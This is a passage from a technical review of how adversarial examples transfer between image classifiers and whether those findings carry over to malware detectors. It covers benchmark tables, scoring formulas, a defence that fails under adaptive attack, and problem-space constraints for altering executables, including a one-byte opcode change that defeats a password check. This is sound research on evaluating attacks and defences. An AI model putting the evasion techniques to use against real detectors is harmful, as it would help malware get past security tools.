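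They also recommend targeted attacks as a stricter test, because random damage to an image is unlikely to produce one particular wrong label. With perturbations limited to 16/255, the best targeted attack transferred 11.7% of the time, and most others had success rates close to zero.

Taking more steps can make an attack transfer less well. In the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, single-step FGSM fooled the ResNet-50 surrogate 49.2% of the time, and the ten-step version fooled it 99.6% of the time. On VGG-16, a different convolutional network, the single-step attack succeeded 54.6% of the time and the ten-step version 36.5%. They attribute this to overfitting, in which extra steps fit the attack to details of the surrogate that other models don't share. An experimenter who tunes an attack on the surrogate alone may therefore reduce its success on other models.

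### Scoring the table

For a surrogate s and a target t, Li and colleagues define the transfer score as

$$T(s,t) = \frac{|\{(x,y) \in A_s : \hat{y}_t \neq y\}|}{|A_s|}$$

where Aₛ is the set of adversarial examples made on s, each with its correct label y, and ŷₜ is the label that t gives. Six models produce 36 cells per dataset. In the six cells on the diagonal, surrogate and target are the same model, so those cells measure white-box attacks. The other 30 measure transfer.

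They then reduce each row and each column to one number:

$$T_{\text{send}}(m) = \sqrt{\sum_{t \neq m} T(m,t)^2} \qquad T_{\text{receive}}(m) = \sqrt{\sum_{s \neq m} T(s,m)^2}$$

The paper calls these scores transmissibility and receivability. A high sending score means that examples made on the model tend to fool other models, which is good for an attacker. A low receiving score means that the model resists examples made elsewhere, which is good for a defender. On CIFAR-100 the normalized scores were:

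| Model type | Sending | Receiving |
|---|---|---|
| ViT | 0.88 | 0.30 |
| Hybrids, average of three | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Convolutional, average of two | 0.59 | 0.96 |

The ViT was both the best surrogate and the hardest target. The same ranking appeared on CIFAR-10 and, less clearly, on STL-10. Li and colleagues suggest that this makes transformers the better choice for defenders too, but they leave open whether the finding extends to malware or network traffic.

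Li and colleagues don't explain how they normalized their scores, so 0.88 does not mean that 88% of the examples transferred. They report in the abstract that examples made on transformers transfer at a rate 25.7% above average. The score of 0.88 is almost exactly 25.7% higher than the mean sending score of the six models, so the reported figure appears to be a relative difference between summary scores, not a difference of 25.7 percentage points.

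Squaring the scores before adding them also gives extra weight to high cells. Some PGD results from Yu and colleagues show how much this can matter. Here are two of their surrogates on the same small set of models, with rates in per cent:

| Surrogate | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 | DeiT-B | Swin-B | DenseNet-121 | Mean | Root of summed squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | – | 10.20 | 29.54 | 14.02 | 11.40 | 16.3 | 36.1 |
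| ResNet-50 | 2.34 | – | 2.38 | 2.86 | 49.04 | 14.2 | 49.2 |

The ViT is the better surrogate by the mean, but ResNet-50 wins easily by the formula of Li and colleagues, entirely because of its success against DenseNet-121. The formula did not produce their result, since it favoured the ViT in their own data. Experimenters should always publish the full table, because a summary alone hides the difference between a surrogate that works moderately well on every target and one that works on only one related model.

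Yu and colleagues also count how many of the 18 models each example fools. PGD examples generated on ResNet-50 fooled about four models on average, including ResNet-50 itself, and only 0.1% fooled all 18. An attacker who gets one try against an unknown model would probably learn more from these counts than from an average rate.

When targets differ in how hard they are to attack directly, Wang, Zheng and colleagues divide the transfer rate by the target's white-box success rate. Examples made on an adversarially trained Swin fooled an adversarially trained ViT 13.6% of the time. A direct attack with full access to that ViT succeeded 42.0% of the time, so the transferred attack was about a third as successful.

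Sampling error is a smaller worry. A measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about ±1.5 percentage points with 4,542 images, and about ±4.4 with the 500 images that Wang, Zheng and colleagues used. These margins cover only the choice of images. Using a different ViT, or retraining the same one, could change the result much more, and Li and colleagues tested only one ViT.

### A study that seems to disagree

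Liu and colleagues also made adversarial examples on a transformer and found that they transferred poorly. They were mainly testing a defence, but they measured undefended classifiers for comparison. The table below gives their mini-ImageNet figures for the basic iterative method at 8/255 with 50 steps. The last column gives the fall in accuracy as a share of clean accuracy.

| Surrogate | Target | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Relative fall |
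|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShuffleNet-V2 | ResNet-34 | 76.37% | 1.69% | 98% |
| ResNet-V2-50 | ResNet-34 | 76.37% | 4.67% | 94% |
| ViT-S/16 | ResNet-34 | 76.37% | 39.69% | 48% |
| ResNet-V2-50 | VGG-19 | 70.33% | 29.37% | 58% |
| ShuffleNet-V2 | ViT-S/16 | 90.53% | 69.18% | 24% |
| ResNet-V2-50 | ViT-S/16 | 90.53% | 76.28% | 16% |

ShuffleNet-V2, ResNet-V2-50 and VGG-19 are all convolutional. Both convolutional surrogates did about twice as well as the ViT against ResNet-34. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the structural differences between transformers and convolutional networks.

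The disagreement with Li and colleagues is only partial. Both studies find that a ViT is a hard target for examples made on convolutional networks. Both also fit the idea that transfer from a ViT to a ResNet works better than transfer the other way, with falls of 48% and 16% here. They conflict over whether a ViT is a better surrogate than a convolutional network, and the designs differ in many ways that could explain it:

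| | Li and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer surrogate | ViT with 86.6 million parameters | ViT-S/16, a smaller version |
| Targets for its examples | Two convolutional models, three others with attention | One convolutional model |
| Training of the targets | Frozen backbone, new final layer | Ordinary training |
| Picture size | 224 × 224 | 64 × 64 |
| Budget and steps | 4/255, 10 steps | 8/255, 50 steps |
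| Images counted | Those all six models got right | The whole test set, with no common filter described |

The choice of targets is the most likely explanation. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, PGD examples made on ViT-B/16 fooled other attention-based models between 14% and 58% of the time, but ordinary convolutional networks only 8% to 17% of the time. Examples made on ResNet-50 fooled convolutional networks more often than attention-based models. Li and colleagues tested examples made on a ViT against five targets, three of which use attention, which would raise the average success rate. Liu and colleagues tested such examples only against a convolutional target.

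The budget and the missing filter are poor explanations on their own. A larger budget usually raises transfer, and counting clean errors makes an attack look stronger, so both should have made Liu and colleagues' ViT look better.

The effects of the other differences are untested, because nobody in these studies varied the transformer's size or the image resolution while holding the rest of the design fixed. The results of Arakelyan and colleagues suggest that frozen backbones raise transfer rates, but they attacked only between models with the same backbone, so we can't tell from them whether freezing helps a ViT surrogate more than a convolutional one. Someone could test this fairly easily by retraining the six models of Li and colleagues in full, filling in the table again, and comparing the ViT to ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 to ResNet-50 cells.

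### Related surrogates and targets

An experimenter can easily get a high transfer rate by choosing target models with architectures similar to the source model's. In the same data, adversarial examples made on ResNet-V2-50 cut the accuracy of ResNet-34 by 94%, but that of VGG-19 by only 58%. An experimenter who tested only ResNets would conclude that transfer almost always works.

Sharing an architecture does not guarantee transfer, however, and how a model was trained can matter more. Wang, Zheng and colleagues made PGD examples on an ordinary ResNet-50 and tested them at 4/255 on an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Only 0.4% worked, compared with 5.6% in the opposite direction.

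Adversarially trained models may make the best surrogates. Wang, Zheng and colleagues report that plain PGD at 16/255 fooled ordinary models 6.2% of the time on average when the surrogate was an ordinary ResNet-50, and 78.5% of the time when it was an adversarially trained Swin. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from 2,000 ImageNet images and warns that widespread adversarial training could give attackers better surrogates. It measures transfer by the target's remaining accuracy, so a lower score means a stronger attack, unlike with a transfer rate.

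Changing the surrogate can make an attack look twelve times better even though the attack itself has not improved. An experiment that compares attacks or surrogates should therefore vary only one of them and hold the other fixed.

### Unfair comparisons between attacks

Published rankings of attacks are unreliable even when the surrogate is fixed. Wang, Ge and colleagues made their examples on ResNet-50 unless an attack required otherwise, used 1,000 images at 16/255, and tested on eight ordinary models and five defences. Several attacks did worse than older ones. VMI-FGSM, which steadies each step using gradients from nearby points, had an average success rate of 52.7%, while two later methods, AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, averaged 36.3% and 39.9%. They blame papers that leave strong earlier methods out of their comparisons.

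It also lists four practices that distort results:

- **Mixing categories.** Some attacks change how the gradient is computed, and others transform the picture before computing it. An attacker can use both at once, so a contest between them says little. Several papers nonetheless compare a new picture-transforming attack with gradient-based ones, which it tends to beat.
- **Old model weights.** The makers of torchvision, a popular software library, have released new ResNet weights that are harder to fool. An attack tested on the old weights may look stronger than it is.
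- **Examples that nobody saved as pictures.** PGD may set a colour value to 121.6, but an ordinary image file stores only whole levels. The review recommends saving each example as a PNG or JPG before testing it.
- **Hidden computing costs.** Many recent attacks average the gradient over numerous altered copies of each picture. Papers often omit the extra cost, so a method that uses many times the computing can look like a cleverer idea.

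The benchmark's averages are flawed because they include the attack's success on the surrogate itself, which is a white-box result. For the iterative version of FGSM, leaving out the surrogate, ResNet-50, lowers the average from 27.7% to 21.7%.

Transfer results can also be hard to replicate. Wang, Ge and colleagues found that an attack called MEF fooled a Swin 88.3% of the time, while Wang, Zheng and colleagues found a rate of 43.8%. Both groups crafted the attack on a ResNet-50 with a perturbation limit of 16/255 and used the same public software. Their filters differed, and their model versions may have too, but neither group isolated the cause.

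It would be fairer to give every attack the same tuning effort, on models that play no part in the final test, than to give every attack the same settings. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022), a study of attacks on commercial image-recognition services, set a confidence parameter of the Carlini–Wagner attack to zero because the rival attacks had no such parameter. The paper acknowledges that an attacker might prefer a large value, and that its conclusions about each attack hold only for the chosen settings.

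The best attack can also depend on the target. Yu and colleagues compared LinBP and SGM, two methods that alter how gradients flow back through ResNet-50. LinBP beat SGM against DenseNet-121 (92.9% to 84.6%) but lost against ViT-B/16 (9.5% to 13.4%). Rankings also changed with the budget.

### Transferred attacks and adaptive attacks

A transfer experiment can also test a defence, but the results can be badly misleading. Liu and colleagues propose a defence called MAPE, an extra network placed in front of the classifier. It estimates the adversarial change in a picture and subtracts it, and the classifier then labels the cleaned picture. Training keeps the classifier's weights frozen and adjusts the extra network to minimise the classifier's loss on cleaned pictures.

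A version of MAPE trained only on adversarial examples from ResNet-34 overfitted to that model. On mini-ImageNet, its accuracy was 7.16 percentage points lower on examples from ShuffleNet-V2 than on those from ResNet-34. MAPE therefore rotates through ten convolutional networks during training, switching after every small batch of images. It favours networks whose outputs differ most from the current network's, and networks it has used least. It also varies the attack and draws perturbation budgets at random between 4/255 and 12/255. This training method cut the gap to 1.69 points.

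Liu and colleagues then tested it against three kinds of attacker. One makes examples on undefended surrogates and knows nothing of the defence. Another trains a copy of the classifier and the defence together, from a different random start. The third has the real classifier and the real defence, and mounts an adaptive attack. The results on mini-ImageNet, as accuracy in per cent, were:

| Defence | Clean pictures | Transferred attacks, average of 12 | Trained copy, iterative attack | Adaptive iterative attack |
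|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.37 | about 5 | 3.39 | 0.03 |
| Adversarial training | 58.39 | about 58 | 29.22 | 15.42 |
| MAPE | 74.86 | about 71 | 54.42 | 0.11 |

MAPE looks nearly perfect against transferred attacks, losing only about four points from its clean accuracy. Under the adaptive attack, its accuracy falls to 0.11%, hardly better than with no defence. Adversarial training is 13 points behind MAPE on transferred attacks but 15 points ahead on the adaptive one.

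None of the transferred examples were made to fool the defended system. Four of the 12 attacks used the same ResNet-34 that MAPE protects, but without MAPE in front of it. The adversarially trained model scored 61.86% on examples from the iterative attack on that ResNet-34, higher than its 58.39% on clean pictures, so that attack was not testing the model.

Liu and colleagues report this failure and point out that two rival defences of the same type, HGD and LDT, also fall below 0.1% under the adaptive iterative attack. They argue that attackers rarely have such complete access. That may be true, but the attacker with a trained copy brought MAPE down from about 71% to 54% without that access, using only knowledge of the design and similar training data.

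MAPE also defended poorly against examples from ViT-S/16. These were much weaker than the convolutional networks' examples against the undefended ResNet-34, yet they reduced MAPE's score to 65.43%, compared with 70.28% for examples from ShuffleNet-V2. All ten networks used to train the defence were convolutional, so its training data included no perturbations of the kind a transformer produces. Testing with only convolutional surrogates would not have revealed this weakness.

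## What image results establish about transferability

Researchers use image experiments to explain why adversarial examples transfer, to rank attacks and models, and to measure transfer rates. The explanations have the best support outside images, because one team tested theirs on Android malware as well as handwritten digits. Rankings hold across some datasets but not others. Transfer rates vary so much that a rate measured on one CIFAR-10 classifier is a poor guide even to the rate on another.

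### Three quantities behind transfer

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, judge how well an example transfers by the target's loss on it. They ask how much that loss rises when the attacker follows the surrogate's gradient instead of the target's. For a small change to the input, the rise is roughly each value's change multiplied by the target's slope for that value, all added up. With an L2 budget of ε, the attacker's best move on the surrogate is a step of length ε along the surrogate's gradient. The target's loss then rises by about

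$$\Delta L \approx \varepsilon \cdot S \cdot R$$

with

$$S = \|\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\|_2 \qquad R = \frac{\nabla_x L(\hat{\theta}, x, y) \cdot \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)}{\|\nabla_x L(\hat{\theta}, x, y)\|_2 \; \|\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\|_2}$$

where θ stands for the target's parameters and θ̂ for the surrogate's.

S is the size of the target's input gradient, which measures how steeply the target's loss can rise and does not depend on the surrogate. R is the gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's and target's gradients. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and negative if the surrogate's attack would lower the target's loss. An attacker with full access to the target has R = 1, so R is the share of the white-box rise in loss that a transferred attack achieves.

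Suppose an input has two values, the target's slopes are 3 and 4, and ε is 0.1. Then S is 5, and a white-box attack raises the loss by 0.5. A surrogate with slopes of 4 and 3 has an alignment of 0.96, so its attack raises the target's loss by 0.48. A surrogate with slopes of 4 and −3 has a gradient of the same size but an alignment of 0, so its attack doesn't change the target's loss.

The third quantity is the variability of the surrogate's loss:

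$$V = \mathbb{E}_D\big[L(\hat{\theta}, x, y)^2\big] - \mathbb{E}_D\big[L(\hat{\theta}, x, y)\big]^2$$

Here E_D averages over surrogates trained on different samples of the same kind of data, so V is the variance of the loss at one input across those surrogates. If V is high, an attack has probably reached a peak in the loss that only one surrogate has. V does not appear in the formula for ΔL, but it is related to whether the attacker's search ends at a point that works on other models.

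The formula assumes the loss is linear, which is reasonable for small budgets or smooth models. Demontis and colleagues warn that S and V are comparable only between models trained with the same learning algorithm. That probably rules out using S to explain why a ViT is a harder target than a ResNet. R has no such restriction, so it could help explain why one surrogate works better than another.

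### Testing the explanation on digits, malware and faces

For the first test, Demontis and colleagues trained different types of classifier to tell handwritten eights from nines, with a weakly and a strongly regularised version of each. Regularisation is a penalty during training that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. They trained surrogates and targets on separate sets of digits, and the attacker never queried the target.

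The size of a model's gradient, S, predicted white-box vulnerability well among models of the same type. Under a white-box attack with an L2 budget of 1, the weakly regularised linear support vector machine (SVM) had an error rate of 96%, while the strongly regularised SVM, which had a smaller gradient, had an error rate of 19%. S was unreliable for comparing different types of model, since the weakly regularised logistic classifier had the largest gradient but was not the easiest to attack.

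Low alignment explained why even near-identical models can fail to share adversarial examples. Two weakly regularised linear SVMs with the same settings, trained on different digits, had an alignment of 0.14. Examples made on one caused a 9% error rate on the other, about a tenth of the white-box figure. Two strongly regularised SVMs had an alignment of 0.88, and the transferred attack caused a 14% error rate, about three quarters of the white-box attack's 19%. Across all pairs of surrogate and target, alignment had a correlation of 0.91 with the ratio of transferred to white-box error, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

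Adversarial examples also transferred better from surrogates with less variable losses. At a budget of 2, stronger regularisation of the linear SVM surrogate was enough to raise the average error across the targets from 22% to 69%. The advantage remained when the surrogates were trained on a fifth as much data.

The malware test used DREBIN, a collection of about 120,000 harmless and 5,000 malicious Android apps. Demontis and colleagues kept the 5,000 most informative of roughly a million yes-or-no features. The attacker could add up to 30 features to an app but could not remove any, because removing them might break the app. An app counted as evading detection if it got past a threshold that flagged 0.5% of harmless apps.

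The main findings held on malware. Strongly regularised surrogates transferred better for all five types of model, and the differences were statistically significant. But alignment predicted transfer less well, with a correlation of 0.69 on malware compared with 0.91 on digits. Squared, those correlations mean that alignment accounts for about 48% of the variation on malware and 83% on digits. One likely reason is that R compares the slopes of all 5,000 features, while an attacker who adds a few features only needs the two models' slopes to be similar for the most useful ones.

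Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, withstood transferred attacks much better in the malware test than in the digit test. On digits, small changes made on almost any surrogate gave them error rates of around 50%, no better than guessing between two classes. Demontis and colleagues traced this to trees that check whether a nearly black pixel is above a tiny threshold. In one case the threshold was 0.002 and the attack raised the pixel from 0 to 0.028. An L2 attack changes almost every pixel, so it is likely to cross some such threshold in every tree. The malware attack changed only a few features, so it missed many of the trees. A researcher who had tested only digits would have warned against using random forests in malware detectors, for a reason that doesn't apply to malware.

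The test on photographs of faces used poisoning, in which the attacker added altered pictures to the training data of classifiers that distinguished one famous person from five others. The results broadly matched those for poisoning on digits, where alignment (R) was again associated with transfer. But strongly regularised surrogates had no significant advantage on faces, which Demontis and colleagues attribute to the small training sets of 300 pictures. In the poisoning test on digits, higher variability (V) even helped some SVM surrogates. V is therefore a less dependable predictor than R. Because the face test covered only poisoning, it provides no evidence about evasion on photographs.

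Of the three quantities, gradient alignment seems most likely to carry over from images to malware detectors. A researcher with both a surrogate and a target detector can compute it quickly without running an attack, but a real attacker cannot, because the calculation requires the target's gradient. The DREBIN result also comes entirely from feature space. Demontis and colleagues say that the constraints of security applications could affect transfer, and leave that for future work.

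### Ranking attacks on different datasets

Researchers often conclude from image experiments that one attack is better than another, but in *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe existing evaluations of transfer attacks as unsystematic and sometimes unfair. Testing whether rankings hold across datasets requires running the same attacks under the same rules on each one.

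Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, did this for white-box attacks. They took well-known attacks such as PGD apart and recombined the pieces. Four loss functions, three ways of weighting the inputs, three norms, four optimisers, a random start or none, and a choice between two ways of keeping values in their legal range make 576 attacks, of which 568 were new. They ran them on seven datasets, four of them from security:

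| Dataset | What the classifier judges | Numbers per input |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Web pages, phishing or legitimate | 48 |
| NSL-KDD | Network traffic | 41 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Network traffic | 48 |
| CIC-MalMem-2022 | Memory contents of malware and harmless programs | 58 |
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 784 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Pictures of clothing | 784 |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs | 3,072 |

They plotted the model's accuracy against the budget for each attack, then built a best-case curve from the lowest accuracy that any attack achieved at each budget. An attack's score is the area between its own curve and the best-case curve, so a smaller area is better. This favours attacks that do well at every budget. The more traditional score, the budget needed to push accuracy below 1%, can be misleading. DeepFool, which moves inputs toward the nearest boundary between classes, cut MNIST accuracy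 sharply with almost no budget but never reached 1%, so the traditional score counted it as a failure.

They compared rankings using the Spearman rank correlation. For n attacks, with d the difference between an attack's ranks on two datasets, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

It equals 1 if the order is the same, about 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Here is an example with invented success rates:

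| Attack | Rate on images | Rank on images | Rate on malware | Rank on malware | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1 | 29% | 2 | 1 |
| B | 87% | 2 | 30% | 1 | 1 |
| C | 60% | 3 | 20% | 3 | 0 |
| D | 33% | 4 | 10% | 5 | 1 |
| E | 30% | 5 | 11% | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. The correlation is high even though every success rate fell by roughly two thirds. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because with only five attacks a random order would reach 0.8 or more about 7% of the time. The attack that ranked first on images also ranked second on malware, so anyone who tested only that attack would miss the strongest one.

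In Sheatsley and colleagues' results, the rankings on CIFAR-10 did not match those on any other dataset, whichever norm they used. Among the other six datasets, rankings carried over readily under L0 and moderately well under L2. Under L∞, rankings on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST were almost identical, as were those on the two network traffic datasets, but rankings carried over less well between images and traffic.

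This result weakens the case for CIFAR-10 as a stand-in, but its cause is uncertain. Sheatsley and colleagues attribute it to the number of input features, since the next largest datasets have about 74% fewer. But they also used a deep convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a much shallower one for the digits and clothing, and small fully connected networks for the security data, two of them with a single hidden layer of 15 units. Network depth could explain the effect as easily as image size. Running the CIFAR-10 attacks on a shallow network would help separate the two explanations.

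The threat model, meaning the attacker's goal, access and limits, also changed the attack rankings. On MNIST, rankings carried over poorly from one norm to another, especially between L0 and L∞. For example, PGD's random start helped in most comparisons on ordinary models, but it changes so many pixels that it immediately uses up most of an L0 budget. Adversarial training sometimes changed the rankings even more. With L2 budgets on MNIST, the ten best attacks against the ordinary model had a median rank of 445 out of 576 against the adversarially trained one.

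None of this directly concerns transfer, which Sheatsley and colleagues left for later work. They also let the attacks alter features without checking that the result was a program or network connection that could exist. They scored attacks by how much accuracy fell, so an attack could count as a success if it got harmless traffic flagged.

Fenaux and colleagues published results for nine transfer attacks on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Ranking the attacks by the errors they caused gives a Spearman correlation of 0.47 between the two datasets when neither the surrogate nor the target has a defence. A random order would give a correlation at least that high about one time in ten. When both models are defended, with the median defended model as the surrogate, the correlation is 0.97. Although the order is then almost the same, the attacks added an average of 9.00 percentage points of error on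 CIFAR-10 and only 4.22 on ImageNet, where the budget was half as large.

Changing the defence can alter the ranking as much as changing the images. On CIFAR-10 alone, the rankings for undefended and defended pairs have a correlation of 0.52.

### How much transfer rates vary on images

The same experiments show that a single transfer rate means little. The table shows how many percentage points three of the nine attacks each added to the clean-image error on CIFAR-10. Each figure is an average over the same 12 undefended or 66 defended targets, with the perturbation budget fixed at 8/255.

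| Surrogate | Target | VNI-FGSM | LGV | SSAH | Average of nine attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | Undefended | 79.57 | 92.45 | 3.28 | 71.43 |
| Undefended | Defended | 3.40 | 3.06 | 0.14 | 2.54 |
| Defended | Undefended | 23.84 | 85.91 | 7.44 | 20.85 |
| Defended | Defended | 17.19 | 6.37 | 0.52 | 9.00 |

With the dataset and budget held fixed, the error that attacks add ranges from 0.14 to 92.45 percentage points. Most attacks did better when the surrogate and target were both defended or both undefended. LGV is a partial exception. It works well against undefended targets even with a defended surrogate, perhaps because it keeps training the surrogate at a high learning rate, which undoes the defence.

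Fenaux and colleagues point out that earlier benchmarks used only undefended surrogates and therefore badly underestimated the danger to defended models. The best attack from an undefended surrogate added 4.61 points of error to the defended CIFAR-10 targets, while the best from a defended surrogate added 17.19, or 3.73 times as much. The strength of the surrogate's defence seemed to matter little. Across ten surrogates, from the least to the most robust, correlations between robustness and transfer ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, though a moderate effect could easily go undetected with so few surrogates.

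Their main finding, that disclosing a defence can make a model easier to attack, depends on much smaller differences. They treat the contest as a game in which the attacker picks a defended or undefended surrogate and the defender picks a defended or undefended target. For VNI-FGSM on ImageNet, the target's total error in per cent is:

| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended surrogate | 58.16 | 30.01 |
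| Defended surrogate | 34.84 | 36.41 |

A defender who can keep the choice of model secret does best by randomly deploying the undefended model 21.53% of the time. The attacker then can't reliably match the defence, and the expected error is 36.07%. If the defender has to announce the choice, they should always use the defended model. The attacker responds with a defended surrogate, and the error is 36.41%, which is 0.34 points higher than when the choice is secret.

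With the same attack on CIFAR-10, the defender should instead always use a defended model, and loses nothing by announcing it. But this result depends on a gap of about a third of a percentage point. A defended surrogate produces an error of 29.82% on undefended targets and 29.47% on defended ones. If the first figure were slightly lower than the second, the defender would again gain from keeping the choice secret.

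Disclosure hurt the defender in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset, by at most 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose among all nine attacks, disclosure did no harm on CIFAR-10 and hurt the defender by 0.18 points on ImageNet. The experiment is good evidence that secrecy can help in principle. It doesn't show whether secrecy would help a malware detector, because the result differs between two sets of photographs and depends on rates that can't be carried over from either set to malware.

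### From three image sets to security data

Li and colleagues argue that their results might extend to security because transfer varied a great deal between architectures but showed "little dependence on input datasets". If the same models ranked highest regardless of the data, the ranking might also hold for malware. The argument is reasonable, but three sets of photographs are only weak evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on the data.

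All three datasets consist of photographs of everyday things, and the two CIFAR sets come from the same larger collection. None resembles the yes-or-no features used in malware detection or the traffic statistics used in intrusion detection. Consistent results across the three suggest that the finding will hold on another set of photographs, but they offer little evidence that it will hold on malware or network traffic.

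The models were also largely the same in all three experiments, because Li and colleagues changed only the final layer of each pretrained network. So every ViT result comes from the same network, with the same weaknesses outside its last layer. This makes the three experiments closer to one experiment repeated than to three independent ones. Even if architecture made no difference, that ViT would have had a one in six chance of being the best surrogate, and if it was the best on CIFAR-10, it would probably have been the best on CIFAR-100 too.

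Even so, the ViT's advantages were much weaker on STL-10, which should have been an easy case because its images come from ImageNet, like the pretraining data. If switching from one set of photographs to another can weaken the effect this much, switching to executables could plausibly remove or reverse it. The attack rankings of Sheatsley and colleagues, which come from the same research group, give another reason for doubt, because the rankings on CIFAR-10 didn't match those on any other dataset. They don't refute Li and colleagues' results, however, because they compare attacks rather than models.

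Their other argument is that transformers for malware detection and for image classification contain the same building blocks. This argument has some merit, because the way a network combines its inputs presumably affects which mistakes it shares with other networks. But a shared design can guarantee little, even between models that have far more in common than a malware transformer and an image transformer do. Two of the linear SVMs in Demontis and colleagues' study had identical designs and settings and learned from the same kind of digits, yet their gradients were nearly at right angles.

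Li and colleagues assume the attacker knows that the target was pretrained on a large common dataset, but companies that build malware detectors may train them on private collections of files. An attacker's surrogate would then share neither pretraining nor data with the target, and the experiment does not show whether a transformer would still be the better surrogate.

Li and colleagues say that more work is needed to extend the findings to security data, and they present their method as a first step. They are less cautious in their conclusion, where they recommend transformers to defenders without limiting the advice to images.

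## Where the conclusions fail for executables

Attacks on images rely on the fact that any list of pixel values in the legal range is a picture, and that a small enough change leaves the picture looking the same. Programs are different because not every sequence of bytes is a valid program, and the size of a change doesn't determine its effect. Changing one byte by the smallest possible amount can reverse a decision in the code, while adding thousands of bytes may make no difference a user could observe.

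### A change of one byte

The x86 processors in most Windows computers read a program as a series of numeric codes. Intel's *Instruction Set Reference* gives 0x74 (116 written in base 16) as the code for "jump if equal", which sends the processor to another part of the program if the last comparison found two equal values. The next code, 0x75 (117), means "jump if not equal", according to the programmer's table *new x86 jumps*.

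A program might compare a typed password with the stored one and jump to the code that opens the user's files if they match. Changing the jump instruction's opcode byte from 116 to 117 makes the program accept any wrong password and reject the right one. In a greyscale image, the same change would lighten a pixel by 1/255, an eighth of the perturbation usually allowed on CIFAR-10.

Nearby codes need not have similar meanings. With a budget of 8/255, FGSM would move this byte to either 124, which means "jump if less", or 108, which is a one-byte instruction to read from a hardware port. If the byte became 108, the processor would treat the following byte, which used to give the length of the jump, as a new instruction. FGSM would damage nearly every byte in the file in this way, including the first two, which have to be the letters MZ for Windows to accept the file as a program.

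The effect also depends on where the byte is. In text, 116 is the letter "t" and 117 is "u", so the change might misspell a message or ruin a web address. The same change would do nothing in an unused gap between two sections. All of these changes have the same size under any norm.

Demetrio, Biggio and Roli (2022), in *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning*, warn that misplacing a single byte will most likely corrupt the whole program. The warning is too strong for the unused gaps in a file, but reasonable for code. Ling and colleagues separate three things that an altered Windows program has to preserve: its format, its ability to run, and its malicious behaviour. Flipping one bit in the data section usually leaves the format valid but is likely to make the program crash. A program that runs may still fail to encrypt or delete the files its author wanted it to, in which case the attacker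 gains nothing by evading the detector.

### From features back to a program

The standard formal account comes from Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*. A program z belongs to the problem space Z. A feature mapping φ turns it into a list of n numbers:

$$\varphi: \mathcal{Z} \to \mathcal{X} \subseteq \mathbb{R}^n, \qquad x = \varphi(z)$$

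The classifier computes a score hᵢ(x) for each label i and picks the label with the highest score. For an attacker who wants label t, the quantity to reduce is

$$f_t(x) = \max_{i \neq t} h_i(x) - h_t(x)$$

which is negative exactly when the classifier picks t. If the only labels are "malicious" and "harmless", it is the malicious score minus the harmless one.

An attack in feature space looks for the best change δ to the numbers:

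$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta} f_t(x + \delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \delta \models \Omega$$

Here Ω is a set of rules about the numbers, and ⊨ means "satisfies". For images, the rules are the legal range and the norm limit. For malware, they might allow an attack to add features but not remove them.

An attack in problem space looks for the best series of changes T to the program itself:

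$$\arg\min_{T \in \mathcal{T}} f_t\big(\varphi(T(z))\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad T(z) \models \Gamma$$

Here 𝒯 is the set of changes the attacker can make, and Γ is the set of constraints that keep the result a working, believable program. The attacker finds out what numbers the detector will receive only after editing the program.

For most malware detectors, φ has no inverse, so an attacker who works out δ* can't directly convert x + δ* back into a program. Different programs can have identical features, as when two apps request the same permissions but use them differently. Some combinations of feature values match no program. For example, no file can import zero functions and also import a particular function, yet an attack that adjusts each feature separately could easily produce that combination.

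An attacker doesn't need an inverse if φ is differentiable, meaning that a slight change to the object produces a slight and predictable change in the features. Pierazzi and colleagues put image classifiers in this group. The features inside an image network don't determine a unique picture, but the attacker can follow the gradient back to the pixels. Program features usually don't change gradually, because an app either contains a certain web address or doesn't, and an instruction can't be partly present. A gradient computed on the features may still show which ones are useful to change, but it doesn't show how to edit the program. A black-box attacker may not even know which features the detector computes, as Ling and colleagues point out.

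Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a working attack on a program can exist only if there is a successful attack in feature space that obeys the feature-space constraints. They also prove that a working attack must exist if, in addition, every feature change those constraints allow corresponds to some valid change to the program. Images meet this extra condition because an attacker can set each pixel independently, but programs generally don't.

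Feature-space experiments on malware are therefore more useful for showing that a detector is safe than for showing that it is vulnerable. If no allowed change to the features fools the detector, no program an attacker builds within those limits will fool it either. But this shows the detector is safe only if Ω allows every feature change a real attacker could make. A limit of ten added features, like the one in the experiments by Wang and colleagues, is much tighter, so a detector that withstands it may still fail against an attacker who adds fifty.

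### The four constraints

The set Γ contains four kinds of constraint. The table compares how a typical image attack meets them with how Pierazzi and colleagues met them in an experiment on Android malware.

| Constraint | What it requires | Image attack | Android experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | The attacker is able to make the change | Any pixel, to any whole level from 0 to 255 | Adding code, but never removing any |
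| Preserved semantics | The object keeps its meaning or function | Assumed if the change is within the norm limit | The added code never runs |
| Plausibility | A person who inspects the object finds nothing odd | Assumed, for the same reason | The added code comes from real harmless apps |
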